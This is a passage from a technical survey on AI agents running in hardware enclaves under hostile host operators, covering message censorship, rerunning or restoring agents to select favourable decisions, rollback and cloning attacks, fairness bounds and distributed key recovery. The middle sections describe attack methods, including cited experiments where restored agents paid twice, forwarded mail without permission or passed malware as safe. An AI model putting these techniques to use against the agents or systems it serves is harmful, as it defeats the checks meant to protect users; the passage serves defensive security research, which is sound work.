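*CACTI* (2020) deals with a similar problem. Its enclave runs on a web user's computer and counts stored timestamps to show that the user isn't making requests too often, which lets the user skip a captcha. The host might hide some timestamps to lower the count. To catch omissions at the start of the period, the enclave requires one timestamp from before it. A conversation can also have a known starting point, but its participants often don't know in advance which message will be the last.

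*Gyokuro* (2026), a protocol for privately checking whether a database contains an entry, puts counters in its signed proofs. It also ties each proof to one entry, so a client notices if the host swaps one proof for another. According to the paper's security analysis, dropping messages does not affect the system's correctness, but this is true only in the sense that a client who receives nothing never receives a wrong answer.

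Signed receipts are more useful in the auction. If Ben bids at 11:50 and has no receipt five minutes later, he still has time to try another route. However, the host could deliver his bid and drop the receipt, and Ben would then wrongly believe he had been excluded. Asking him to acknowledge the receipt doesn't solve this, because the host could drop the acknowledgement too.

A heartbeat is a short signed message that an agent sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. Several missed heartbeats in a row suggest that the agent has stopped or lost its connection. If the host blocks only Ben, the other bidders can't detect this from heartbeats, because the host still lets them reach Ana.

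Every heartbeat could include a list of fingerprints of the bids the agent has received. If Ana forwards her copy to Ben, he can see that his bid is missing, and the agent's signature lets him prove it to others. He still can't prove that he sent the bid. Receipts and heartbeats reveal that something is wrong, sometimes in time to act on it, but they don't get a blocked message through.

### Relays and hidden destinations

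*Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (Gebele, Mutzel and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction in which an enclave checks bids by querying n services, chosen at random from a public list of m, about the state of a blockchain. Once the enclave has signed the result, anyone may deliver it to the blockchain, and the winner has an obvious reason to do so. The paper contrasts this with Trustee, an earlier enclave auction whose single message relay could censor or delay the outcome.

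Using several relays prevents any one of them from blocking a message, but the host still can, because the agent's connections to all the relays pass through the host's network card. The host could even block the honest services and leave the agent with answers only from dishonest ones. An agent is safer if it waits when answers are missing than if it decides based on whatever arrives.

Relays offer more protection when they also hide who is talking to whom. Tor, a public anonymity network, sends traffic through a chain of relays so that no single relay can identify both the sender and the recipient. If every bidder reaches the agent through Tor, the host cannot pick out Ben by his address. Alpos and colleagues argue that a sealed-bid auction should hide the bidder's identity and the existence of a bid as well as its amount. For example, a rival who knows nobody else has bid can safely offer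 very little.

The size and timing of messages can still reveal who sent them. The bidders and the agent can make all their messages the same length and send them at fixed times, with dummy messages in between, but this uses more bandwidth and adds delay. If this hides who sent each message, the operator can't block a particular bidder, but he can still deliver his own bid early and then drop everything that arrives in the last ten minutes.

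### Posting to a public ledger

A blockchain can serve as a noticeboard that the host doesn't control. *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (2023) models it as a public bulletin board with two functions:

- write(m, t) tries to post message m with a tip t, and returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
- read() returns every message posted during the period.

The paper defines the board's resistance to censorship through the relationship between the tip and the success of the post.

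In a ledger-based version of the auction, bidders post their encrypted bids to a blockchain, where the agent reads them. A smart contract holds the artwork and releases it only if the agent's signed result covers every posted bid. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) describes a check of this kind as a defence against an enclave auctioneer who favours some bidders. If the host hides Ben's bid from the agent, the result will omit that bid and the contract will reject it. The operator can still stop the whole auction, but he can't remove one bidder and let it finish.

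A ledger can also prevent delays from changing an outcome. In the design by Gebele and colleagues, bidders pay into escrow accounts, and the enclave reads each balance as it stood at a fixed block, ignoring later payments. It therefore finds the same winner whenever it runs. Their prototype ran on test networks and emulated the enclave's protections in software, so it demonstrates the message flow but not resistance to a hostile host.

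AttestMesh's *Security model* describes a simpler use of a ledger. AttestMesh, a small project that connects enclaves through dstack's gateway, uses an indexing service to tell members quickly about changes recorded on a blockchain. Members also check the blockchain themselves, so if the indexer omits a change, they still find it, but later.

However, messages sent to a blockchain can also be censored. Alpos and colleagues explain that a single computer, the proposer, chooses what goes into each block and can leave out rivals' bids while adding its own. On Ethereum, the next block comes about 12 seconds later, so this does the most harm to bids made close to the deadline.

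One way to prevent this is for each bidder to send a concealed version of the bid to 2f + 1 timestampers, of whom at most f are dishonest. The timestampers' signatures form a certificate that the bid existed before the deadline, and a second committee ensures that the auction includes every certified bid. An honest bidder must send the bid early enough to allow for the longest network delay plus the largest difference between clocks. If these are 3 seconds and 1 second, the bid must go out at least 4 seconds before the deadline.

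Timestampers could also help Ben prove his case in the original auction. A certificate alone would show that he had prepared a bid, but not that he had sent it to the agent. If the timestampers forwarded every bid to the agent themselves, Ben could not have withheld his bid. If several independent timestampers then delivered Ana's bid but failed to deliver Ben's, the fault would almost certainly be at the agent's end of the connection.

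### A host that cuts every link

Zhou and colleagues name censorship resistance as one of dstack's four principles. They define it as keeping users' data beyond any single entity's control and protecting its availability against denial of service. Two features are meant to achieve this. A deployer can run several instances of an application, and an instance on another machine can decrypt the stored data because the keys do not depend on one processor. These features help an agent resume elsewhere, but they don't prevent a host from blocking its messages.

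Their threat model has two network attacks, redirecting users to a false application and intercepting traffic, but they don't discuss a host that drops packets. zkSecurity's audit covered the attestation libraries, the software inside the virtual machine and the operating-system image, but not the gateway. Phala promises that an application's network traffic stays confidential even from an attacker with full control of the host's operating system. The *Security model* in dstack's code repository addresses availability more directly, stating that the host operator can shut enclaves down and advising deployers to use several regions and providers.

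Each of the communication defences needs a working connection between the agent and the outside world. If the operator unplugs the network cable, the agent can't send a receipt or a heartbeat, reach a relay, or read the ledger. Adding a second network card or a mobile modem wouldn't help, because the operator could disconnect that too. Alpos and colleagues make this dependence explicit by assuming that every honest party's messages arrive within a known maximum delay. They note that without this assumption, an honest bid might never arrive before the deadline.

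From outside, an agent that has lost every connection looks the same as one whose machine is off. The people dealing with it can only decide beforehand what should happen if it goes silent. The auction contract could return the artwork to the seller and the money to the bidders if no valid result arrives by six o'clock, but only if the contract holds the money. In the design by Gebele and colleagues, the enclave holds the keys to the escrow accounts and has to sign every refund, so they run it on a network of machines that they assume stays available. If it ran on a single host, the operator could freeze every bid by disconnecting that machine.

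## Influencing decisions by stopping and restarting the agent

A host operator who cannot alter an agent's decision can sometimes discard it and make the agent decide again. Suppose an agent in an enclave settles a bet by tossing a fair coin, and the operator wins on heads. If the coin lands heads, he lets the result out. If it lands tails, he cuts the power before the result leaves the machine, restarts the agent and lets it toss once more. He wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, even though each toss is fair and the agent's code never changes. Cryptographers use the term "selective abort" for stopping a computation at a chosen moment so that an unwanted result never takes effect.

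His advantage comes entirely from the second toss. If the people betting had agreed that a missing result counts as tails, cutting the power would gain him nothing.

### Choosing among genuine runs

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent can reach different decisions on the same request. Suppose an agent decides applications to a small grant fund, and the operator of its machine has written a weak application under another name. The agent approves this application in 20% of fresh runs, meaning runs in which it has no memory of having decided the application before.

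If he runs the agent ten times, the chance that every run ends in refusal is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one approval is about 89%. He releases the approval, and the fund never learns of the refusals. The approval comes from the published code on genuine hardware, so it passes every check that attestation allows.

| Chance of approval in one run | At least one approval in 10 runs | At least one approval in 100 runs |
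|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As the top row shows, the operator can only select among decisions the agent might really make. He can widen the selection a little by running the agent at different times, when the prices or search results it consults have changed.

Long tasks are easier to influence if the agent saves its progress. Suppose an application has to pass three independent stages, each with a 20% chance. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the operator would need 125 runs on average. If the agent saves its state after each stage, and the operator can tell whether the application passed, he repeats only the stage that failed. He then needs an average of five attempts per stage, or 15 in all. Developers save an agent's state often so that a crash loses little work, but this also shortens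 each of the operator's attempts.

### What the operator has to observe

Rerunning the agent helps an operator only if he can tell, at least roughly, whether a result is good or bad for him while he can still prevent it from taking effect. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) examines 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains. In seven of them, the enclave encrypts its answer for the client, so the host cannot read the answers and pick one.

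Encryption doesn't help the grant fund if the agent sends its decision to the applicant, because the applicant is the operator and can decrypt it. Even when the agent sends the decision to someone else, the operator may be able to infer it from the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent contacts a payment service only after an approval, the operator can tell from that connection that the agent approved the application.

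Even a weak hint about what the agent decided lets the operator influence the outcome. Suppose the agent approves a request in 20% of runs, and 90% of approvals but only 10% of refusals produce a long message. The operator restarts the agent until he sees a long message, then releases it unread. In any single run, a long approval has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and a long refusal 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The message he releases is therefore an approval with probability 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%, compared with 20% without interference. To remove the hint, the agent has to send messages of the same length to the same addresses at the same times, whatever it decides.

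### Old states and second copies

An agent that remembers refusing an application might refuse it again. To get a fresh run, the operator has to erase that memory, which he can do without reading it.

Wilde and colleagues describe an enclave that starts in state s₀ and computes each new state from the previous one and the latest input, so s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) and s₂ = f(s₁, i₂). It seals each state to disk. In a rollback, the operator stops the enclave after it has saved s₁, restarts it and supplies s₀. The enclave then processes its next input as if i₁ had never arrived. Sealing does not prevent this, because the enclave can verify that it wrote the data but not that the data are the latest.

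The operator can also start a second enclave from the same saved state and run both. Briongos, Karame and colleagues explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that SGX prevents the operator from copying a running enclave's memory. But two enclaves with the same code on the same machine share a sealing key, and SGX offers no way to tell them apart. The operator could therefore run ten copies of the grant agent side by side instead of running one copy ten times. Security researchers call this cloning, and they use "forking" for any attack, by rollback or cloning, that creates two conflicting histories of one program.

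A running program can detect old data by comparing what it reads from disk with fingerprints held in its protected memory. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rollbaccine*, point out that the operator can crash the program first, which wipes those fingerprints, and then replace the disk's contents with an older copy. The restarted program can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash. In their example, a program blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who restores the old count after each round of guesses can keep guessing indefinitely. A rule that each applicant gets one decision would fail in the same way if the grant agent kept its list of past applicants on disk.

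Sometimes an attacker can leave an old count on the disk without tampering with it, just by timing a crash. If the program can answer before the new count reaches the disk, the attacker can cut the power between the answer and the write.

### Attacks that researchers have carried out

Wilde and colleagues tried cloning on the test networks of three blockchain platforms. On Phala's test network, they cloned an enclave that held a single true-or-false value, then cut the clone off from new transactions. After a transaction changed the value from false to true, the clone still returned "false", and the client could not tell which copy the response came from.

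On a platform called Ten, each enclave draws a random number, and the one with the lowest number proposes the next batch of transactions. One enclave competing against nine others should win 10% of the time. If its operator runs nine copies of it, they make nine of the 18 draws and would win 50% of the time. Wilde and colleagues got two copies running and forwarding proposals, but they could not measure the improvement in a real contest because the test version did not return the random numbers.

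To estimate how common the weakness is, Briongos and colleagues studied the designs of 72 SGX applications, without attacking live systems, and judged 14 open to cloning. Three of the 14 already had rollback protection, which suggests that developers often guard against old data but overlook second copies.

Experiments on AI agents have so far used ordinary agent software outside enclaves, where restoring an earlier state is a normal feature. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that rejected any transfer with a previously used reference number. When they restored the agent to a point just before the payment, it paid again with a new reference number in all ten trials, and the bank accepted both payments. In ten trials without a restore, the agent never paid twice. They also restored an agent to a point when it held a manager's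 unused single-use approval. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates attacks on three very different agent tools, causing one to pay twice, one to forward mail without permission and one to accept malware as verified. The malware attack works because some tools restore only part of an agent's state. An agent might delete malware from a set of files, scan them and record that the files passed. If someone then restores the old files but leaves the record in place, the agent will release the malware as safe. In a wider test of 1,735 task runs on five frameworks, Wu and colleagues found that such failures were common.

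These experiments did not involve a hostile host, and Zheng and colleagues used only one model and a handful of trials. Still, the experiments show that agents behave differently after a restore in ways that matter. An enclave would not prevent this, because a restored agent inside one would also run unaltered code.

### Fairness when one party can quit

Cryptographers studied selective abort long before enclaves existed. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages. If one quits, the other must still produce a result, so it uses a default.

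Suppose the operator and a customer toss a coin by exchanging bits. The operator picks a secret bit x, 0 or 1, and sends it encrypted. The customer replies with a bit y. The operator then reveals the key, and the result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Neither can choose a bit based on the other's, but the operator learns the result first and can withhold the key if he dislikes it. If the customer then replaces x with a random bit, the operator gets his preferred result with an overall probability of 3/4, as in the bet.

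Cleve describes a longer version that reduces this advantage, in which the two parties make r tosses and take the majority. Withholding a key then changes the count by at most one toss, which matters only when the count is close, so the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√r.

No protocol can remove the advantage completely. Cleve defines a bit's bias as the distance between its probability of being 0 and 1/2. He proved that if two honest parties agree on the result with probability at least 1/2 + ε after r rounds, then one of them can cheat and bias the other's result by at least

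ε / (4r + 1).

If the parties always agree, ε is 1/2, and for ten rounds the minimum is 0.5 ÷ 41, or about 1.2 percentage points. One party can therefore raise the chance of some result from 50% to at least 51.2%.

The proof follows the parties' defaults through the protocol. Before they exchange any messages, their defaults are independent. By the end, the results agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so some of the messages must have made the defaults more likely to agree. A cheater can follow the protocol up to such a point, work out its own default, and use it to decide whether to quit immediately or one message later. Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple cheats, nearly all of this form, and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them achieves that bias. The cheats involve no forged messages, only stopping, which a host operator can always do.

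Moran, Naor and Segev's *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* states the result as a bias of order 1/r in any two-party toss of r rounds. Beimel, Omri and Orlov's *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* describes its extension to larger groups in which at least half the members may be malicious. If fewer than half are faulty, the protocols Cleve discusses make the bias negligible. An outsider who deals with a single host is in the two-party case, and can escape it only by bringing in other machines that the operator doesn't control.

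If an agent in an enclave encrypts the result for the customer alone, the operator can't use it to decide whether to quit. But the customer then learns the result first, and if she dislikes it she can claim that it never arrived. Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, found that Cleve's limit still applies to enclaves without trustworthy clocks. They could guarantee, when both sides had such clocks, that if one party gets the result, the other gets it within a bounded time.

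*Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a public bulletin board, such as a blockchain. Each party holds an encrypted copy of the result and can unlock it only by posting a message that lets everyone else unlock theirs, so nobody can read the result and then keep it from the others. The operator can still prevent everyone from getting the result, but has to do so without knowing what it is.

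### Counters that detect old states

The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number that can go up but never down. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes SGX designs in which the enclave raises the counter and seals the new value with its state as a version number. On restart, the enclave compares the sealed value with the trusted counter, a check that *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) explains for RISC-V processors. If the state is number 41 and the counter is at 42, someone has supplied an old copy.

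The agent has to raise the counter before it makes its decision. If it decides first, the operator can look at the result and cut the power while the counter still matches the old state. Wilde and colleagues describe a protocol called Proof of Luck, in which the enclave raises the counter before it draws a random number, then checks that the counter has the expected value. Copies started in parallel raise the counter too, so all but one of them find a mismatch and produce nothing.

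Raising the counter before saving the state creates a new way to stop the agent. If the power fails after the counter reaches 42 but before the agent has saved state 42, the newest state on disk is 41, and the agent will refuse to start. This can happen by accident, or an operator could cause it deliberately. Chu and colleagues note that, more generally, detecting a rollback turns it into a denial of service, because the program can detect that its data are old but doesn't have the new data.

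Hardware counters are also hard to get. Wilde and colleagues report that they wear out and that most platforms no longer support them, and Briongos and colleagues report that they are unavailable for SGX in the cloud. ROTE (2017) and Nimble (2023) rely on a group of machines instead. With five machines, for example, the agent could wait until three have stored each new version number, and ask three for the latest number when it restarts. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so at least one answer is up to date. To hide the latest number, the agent's operator would need some of those machines to report a wrong number or lose the one they stored.

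The other machines might lose their records if someone rolls them back as well. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, designed replicated storage that recovers even if any number of its machines are rolled back, provided this does not happen too often. Setting up such a group can also require a trusted party. According to Briongos and colleagues, ROTE relies on an administrator to prevent cloning during setup.

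Rollbaccine, the system built by Chu and colleagues, copies the disk's contents to other machines, along with evidence of which version is current, so a restarted program can recover its latest data. It slowed programs by at most 19% in most of their tests, and it was 208 times faster than Nimble on work with many writes. It also needs no changes to the program, whereas a developer using Nimble has to identify which data to protect.

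If the operator disconnects the agent, it can't reach any of these groups. A careful agent then has to wait, so the operator can keep it from deciding but can't make it decide from an old state.

### Recording the request before the run

The grant fund could post every application to a blockchain before the agent sees it and use a smart contract that accepts only one decision on each. This alone doesn't prevent repeated runs. The operator can run the agent ten times in private and submit one approval, and the contract will still receive only one decision for that application.

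The fund also has to establish which run of the agent counts. Wilde and colleagues recommend ephemeral identities, which means that each enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and never saves it to disk. In the grant fund's case, before considering an application, the agent would post its public key beside it, and the contract would accept only a decision signed with the first key posted. If the operator restarted the agent, the first key would be lost. The restarted agent, or any second copy, would have a different key, so the contract would reject its decision.

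If no decision arrives by a deadline, the contract should treat that as a refusal. The operator can then turn an approval into a refusal by cutting the power, but can't raise the chance of approval above 20%.

For this to work, the agent has to verify that its key is on the blockchain, because the host relays everything it learns about the blockchain. Otherwise the operator could show each of ten copies a false record containing that copy's key, wait for one to approve, and only then post the approving copy's key. Wilde and colleagues warn that an enclave needs a connection to at least one honest blockchain node, and that some blockchains can temporarily split into two versions. Posting also takes time. At Ethereum's 12 seconds per block, an agent that recorded 40 steps one after another would wait at least eight minutes.

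An alternative is to derive the agent's randomness from the request, so that the operator can repeat runs but gains nothing by it. The enclave holds a secret key k and computes its random choices from k and the application's number, using a function whose output nobody can predict without k. Every run on application 318 then uses the same random choices and, if everything else is also the same, produces the same decision. Kaptchuk, Green and Miers (2019), in *Giving State to the Stateless*, built on this idea to give an enclave a reliable memory without a counter. In their design, the enclave takes its next step only on proof that the input is on a public ledger, and it derives its randomness from the ledger entry, so repeating a step reveals nothing new.

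The fund would have to limit how many applications each person can submit. If the operator can submit ten slightly different versions of his application, each gets its own number and its own random choices, and his chance of an approval goes back up to about 89%. Enforcing the limit requires an identity check, which no enclave provides.

### Decisions made with an outside model

Many agents, like tee_hee_he, query a language model that runs on someone else's machines. Most of the randomness in their decisions then comes from outside the enclave, so a secret key held by the agent doesn't affect it.

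Setting a language model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word, doesn't solve this. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding in graphics processors still makes the text vary from one run to the next. They note that existing rollback protection for enclaves assumes deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An agent that rebuilds its memory by replaying old requests through an outside model may end up with a different memory.

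An outside model can also give the operator a second try without a restart. If the agent's code resends a query when no answer arrives within a minute, the operator can drop the packets carrying the model's answer and the model will generate a new one. A counter doesn't help, because the agent's saved state never went backwards, and the agent still has the key it registered. The operator can't read the encrypted answers, but if refusals tend to be longer than approvals, an answer's length may be enough to guess which it is.

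The agent could treat a lost answer as a refusal, but then ordinary network faults would also cause honest applications to fail. A better solution would be for the model's provider to store the first answer to each numbered query and resend it on request. The operator could then delay that answer but not replace it with a different one. The provider would have to cooperate and tell repeated queries from new ones.

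ACRFence, a defence proposed by Zheng and colleagues, applies a similar principle to an agent's actions. It records each irreversible action, such as a payment, and the reply. If a restored agent tries to repeat the action in slightly different words, a second language model detects the match and returns the recorded reply. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be fooled. ACRFence would also need to keep its record somewhere the host can't roll back.

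If the language model runs inside the enclave, the agent controls the randomness and can try to make the arithmetic repeatable too. Running the model there requires protected graphics processors. An agent that searches the web or checks prices would still get different information on each run.

### Host-independent autonomy

An operator who selects among an agent's decisions deprives it of what Grigor and colleagues call host-independent autonomy. Such autonomy requires that everyone can check that every output they see came from the declared agent, and that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means. Their examples of covert means are manipulating timing, suppressing outputs and exploiting side channels (indirect signals such as timing).

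VET's developers say their system achieves the first part but not the second. Their threat model assumes a fully malicious host that can't break standard cryptography or compromise the outside services the agent relies on. The host can see an output before deciding whether to pass it on, which is what an operator needs to select among runs.

VET's formal definition of an authentic output shows why proofs alone can't rule out selection. A message is authentic if some valid run of the declared agent produced it. After ten valid runs of the grant agent, the one approval is therefore as authentic as the nine refusals. To exclude selection, a definition would have to refer to all the runs that took place, including those that nobody outside the host machine knows about.

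In Grigor and colleagues' tests, their trading agent took an average of 5.8 seconds to produce a decision with its proof. At that speed, a host's operator could collect ten authentic decisions in about a minute and submit the one they liked best.

They suggest adding a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. If a decision had to include the latest number and arrive within ten seconds, the host would have time to run the trading agent only once. But the host could still start ten copies at once when the number appeared, and all ten would finish in time.

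## Keeping keys and memory when a machine disappears

An operator who wants to get rid of an agent can switch the machine off and leave it off. What the agent loses depends on where its keys and memory were stored and whether anyone else can restore them.

### What an enclave loses when it stops

When the machine disappears, everything in the enclave's working memory is lost, including the task the agent was working on, whatever it had learned since it last saved its state, and any key it had never written to disk.

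The files on disk survive but may be unreadable, because an SGX enclave's sealing key comes from a secret built into the processor. Zhou and colleagues explain that another processor running identical code gets a different key. The deployer could therefore copy the sealed files to other machines but not open them there. If the original processor fails, or its owner refuses to restart the enclave, the agent's saved memory is effectively lost.

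The agent can lose its identity too. In *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, Zhou and Yin point out that applications also rely on keys derived from the hardware secret to sign messages and set up encrypted connections. A replacement could run the same code, but it couldn't sign as the old agent, so customers would have no way to recognise it.

Some enclaves have no lasting storage. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are an example, according to Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*. To save anything, an agent in such an enclave has to send it out through the host.

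### A wallet key in a single enclave

Suppose an agent creates its wallet key inside an enclave, and customers pay $40,000 into the wallet.

If the key is only in working memory and the operator cuts the power, nobody can ever move the money again, so the operator has nothing left to bargain with.

Sealing the key to disk lets the agent recover from an accidental power cut, but it also lets a hostile operator shut the machine down and demand a ransom to restart it. He can't steal the $40,000, but he could demand $10,000 to switch the machine back on, and paying would cost the owners less than refusing. They can't take the disk to a competitor, because only his processor can unseal the key. He could make the same demand again next month.

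The deployer could remove this threat by keeping a copy of the key, but could then spend the money, which the makers of tee_hee_he wanted to prevent. A better backup would be usable only by another enclave running the same code. A key management service (KMS) provides this by giving an agent's keys to any enclave that proves it runs the approved code.

### How dstack gives a new machine its keys

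The developers of dstack promise that each application's keys survive hardware failure, and they list OpenRouter and NEAR AI among the companies using the framework in production. dstack also has a local mode that ties keys to one machine, which Phala recommends only for development, testing and single-machine deployments. In the mode meant for production, a new machine gets its keys as follows:

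1. The first machine of the key service generates a random root key inside its own enclave. An administrator records its attestation on a blockchain. Any machine that joins later needs an entry there too, and the first machine checks its attestation before sharing the root key.
2. The service computes each application's keys from the root key.
3. When an agent starts on a new machine, it opens an encrypted connection to the key service, and each checks the other's attestation.
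4. The key service reads the application's own smart contract, which lists the approved versions of the code and the approved machines.
5. If the code and the machine are both on the lists, the service sends the keys. The agent can then open its encrypted disk and sign payments.

The computation in step 2 is what frees the keys from the processor. Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, give this formula for the key that encrypts an agent's saved data:

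SealingKey_epoch = KDF(RootKey, (deployer_id, app_hash, nonce, "seal", epoch))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns the root key and a list of labels into a new key, and nobody can recover the root key from the new one. The labels identify the deployer, the application's code, the key's purpose and the current period, or epoch. The nonce is an additional number that distinguishes otherwise identical requests. Because the same inputs always give the same key and none of them comes from the processor, the service can recompute an agent's keys for a new machine without having stored them.

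In this early draft, changing the code changes app_hash and therefore the key. In the version zkSecurity audited, an application keeps its original identifier when the deployer updates the application, so an updated agent can still derive its old wallet key.

A key service can recompute only the keys it derived. If an agent generates its own wallet key or sets its own password, as tee_hee_he did, that secret survives only if the agent saved it somewhere that outlasts the machine.

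### Changing the keys

The service can change an agent's sealing key by moving to a new epoch. The agent then encrypts its data with the new key and deletes the old one, so an attacker who later breaks into the enclave can't use the old key to read earlier copies of the data. If a machine looks suspicious, the service can stop sending it new keys, and the agent on that machine can't read anything saved afterwards.

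Re-encrypting a large database takes a long time and usually interrupts the agent's work. Zhou and Yin would therefore rotate keys regularly but let developers decide whether to re-encrypt old data.

If someone may have stolen the root key, the service can replace it. Zhou and colleagues describe a handover during which the old and new root keys both work, so that applications can re-encrypt their data before the service destroys the old key. A host operator could exploit this by keeping an agent offline until the handover ends. The agent's backup would then be permanently unreadable, because nobody could compute the key that encrypts it. A wallet key derived from the old root key creates a similar problem, because the agent has to move its money to a new address before the handover ends.

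### Who can refuse a key

An agent with a perfect backup still can't resume if someone withholds its keys. In dstack, several parties can do this.

| Who | How they can keep keys from a restarted agent |
|---|---|
| Owner of the application's contract | Leaves the new machine or the code off the approved lists |
| Administrator of the key service's shared contract | Withdraws approval from the application or its operating-system image |
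| Operators of the key service's machines | Switch their machines off or drop the agent's request |
| Operator of the agent's new host | Drops the request, or gives the agent a wrong address for the key service |
| Companies supplying blockchain data | Tell the key service that the contract has not approved the agent |

The contract's owner is usually the deployer. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* stresses that the company's servers can't change an application's contract, because every change needs the owner's signature. But Phala operates the shared contract, which lists the approved operating-system images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the shared contract controls an application's whole lifecycle because it governs who receives keys.

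The list of approved machines can block an agent by accident. According to Phala's *Device Management*, each machine's entry is a fingerprint of a hardware identifier, which can change after a firmware update or a motherboard replacement. The key service then treats the machine as unapproved, and the agent can't restart there until the owner approves the machine again.

Suppose the agent that pays a supplier every Friday loses its machine on Thursday evening. Its owner has put the contract under a timelock, which delays every change by 48 hours so that others can object. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours for production, with no way to skip it in an emergency. If the replacement machine isn't already on the list, the agent can't start until Saturday evening and misses the payment. The owner could have avoided this by approving a spare machine in advance.

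If the deployer has died or lost the owner's key, nobody can add a machine. The agent can then run only on the machines already listed, and once those are gone it can't run again. An owner can prevent this with a setting that allows any machine in Phala's cloud that the key service already trusts, but this weakens the public record of where the agent has run.

A key service may also deny keys to a whole class of processors. Oasis, a blockchain network that runs confidential contracts in enclaves, excluded some Intel platforms after a researcher disclosed that attackers could obtain secret keys from a discontinued processor. One of its developers described the exclusion in a reply to Zhou and Yin. An agent on an affected platform could lose access to its keys even if neither its code nor its host was at fault.

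### Full copies or shares of a key

A key service on a single machine has the same weakness as an agent on a single machine. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to spread the root key over several machines.

In the simpler version, every machine holds a full copy of the key. The key survives as long as one machine does, but a thief needs to break into only one machine to steal it. Threshold sharing instead splits the key among n machines so that any k of them, but no fewer, can use or rebuild it.

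Adi Shamir's method from 1979, which Zhou and colleagues use, hides the key in a curve. To share the number 7 among five machines so that any three can recover it, choose a random parabola that equals 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x².

The machines receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 and f(5) = 92. Three points determine a parabola, so any three machines can find f(0). Using the values at 1, 2 and 3, f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points leave every value of f(0) possible. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

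The machines can also change their shares without changing the key. If they add the values of a random parabola that is zero at x = 0, say 4x + x², the first three shares become 17, 35 and 61, and 3 × 17 − 3 × 35 + 61 is still 7. A thief who stole the shares 12 and 23 before the change and 61 after it would calculate 28 instead of 7. To get the key, a thief must steal three shares between one change and the next.

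To compare the two approaches, suppose that each of five machines has a 0.05 probability of being lost and a 0.02 probability of a break-in over some period, all independently. With full copies, the key is lost only if all five machines are:

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003.

It leaks unless all five resist attack:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096.

With three-of-five shares, losing the key takes at least three lost machines:

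10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

Replacing 0.05 with 0.02 and 0.95 with 0.98 gives the probability that a thief breaks into at least three, about 0.00008.

| Machines needed to use the key | Probability of losing it | Probability of leaking it | Operators who must refuse to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full copies) | 0.0000003 | 0.096 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.0038 | 4 |
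| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.00008 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.0000008 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.000000003 | 1 |

A single machine would lose the key with probability 0.05 and leak it with probability 0.02. Three-of-five sharing is about 40 times less likely to lose the key and about 250 times less likely to leak it. Keeping a full copy on each of the five machines makes loss far less likely than with one machine, but makes a leak almost five times more likely. Requiring all five machines lets any one operator block access to the key.

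These figures depend heavily on the machines failing independently. If there is also a 1% chance that one event removes all five, such as a cloud company closing the account that pays for them, the probability of loss under three-of-five sharing rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011. Similarly, a flaw in one processor model, or a physical attack that works on all of them, would undermine the protection against leaks.

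The Oasis developer said its key manager supports both approaches. Each committee of machines can hold copies of a root key or use a scheme that periodically changes the key shares, and each committee sets its own threshold. Oasis has no single root key for the whole network, so a failed committee affects only the applications that use it.

It is less clear how far dstack has got. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had developed the threshold version, but Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* calls the root key "a single point of trust" and lists threshold generation among its plans.

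### Recovery after missed messages

Threshold sharing can also protect a key that an agent generated itself. Phala and Fairblock, a company whose FairyRing network stores and uses keys in shares, published a design that starts the recovery automatically:

1. The agent generates its wallet key in an enclave, encrypts it and spreads the shares needed to decrypt it across FairyRing.
2. At regular intervals, the agent submits the encrypted key to a smart contract. Each submission also serves as a heartbeat.
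3. If the submissions stop for longer than a set time, the contract lets a previously approved address, such as a backup administrator's, request the key.
4. FairyRing's machines jointly decrypt the key and send it to a new enclave or to another chosen destination.

In a shorter account of the design, Phala also requires authorisation through on-chain governance.

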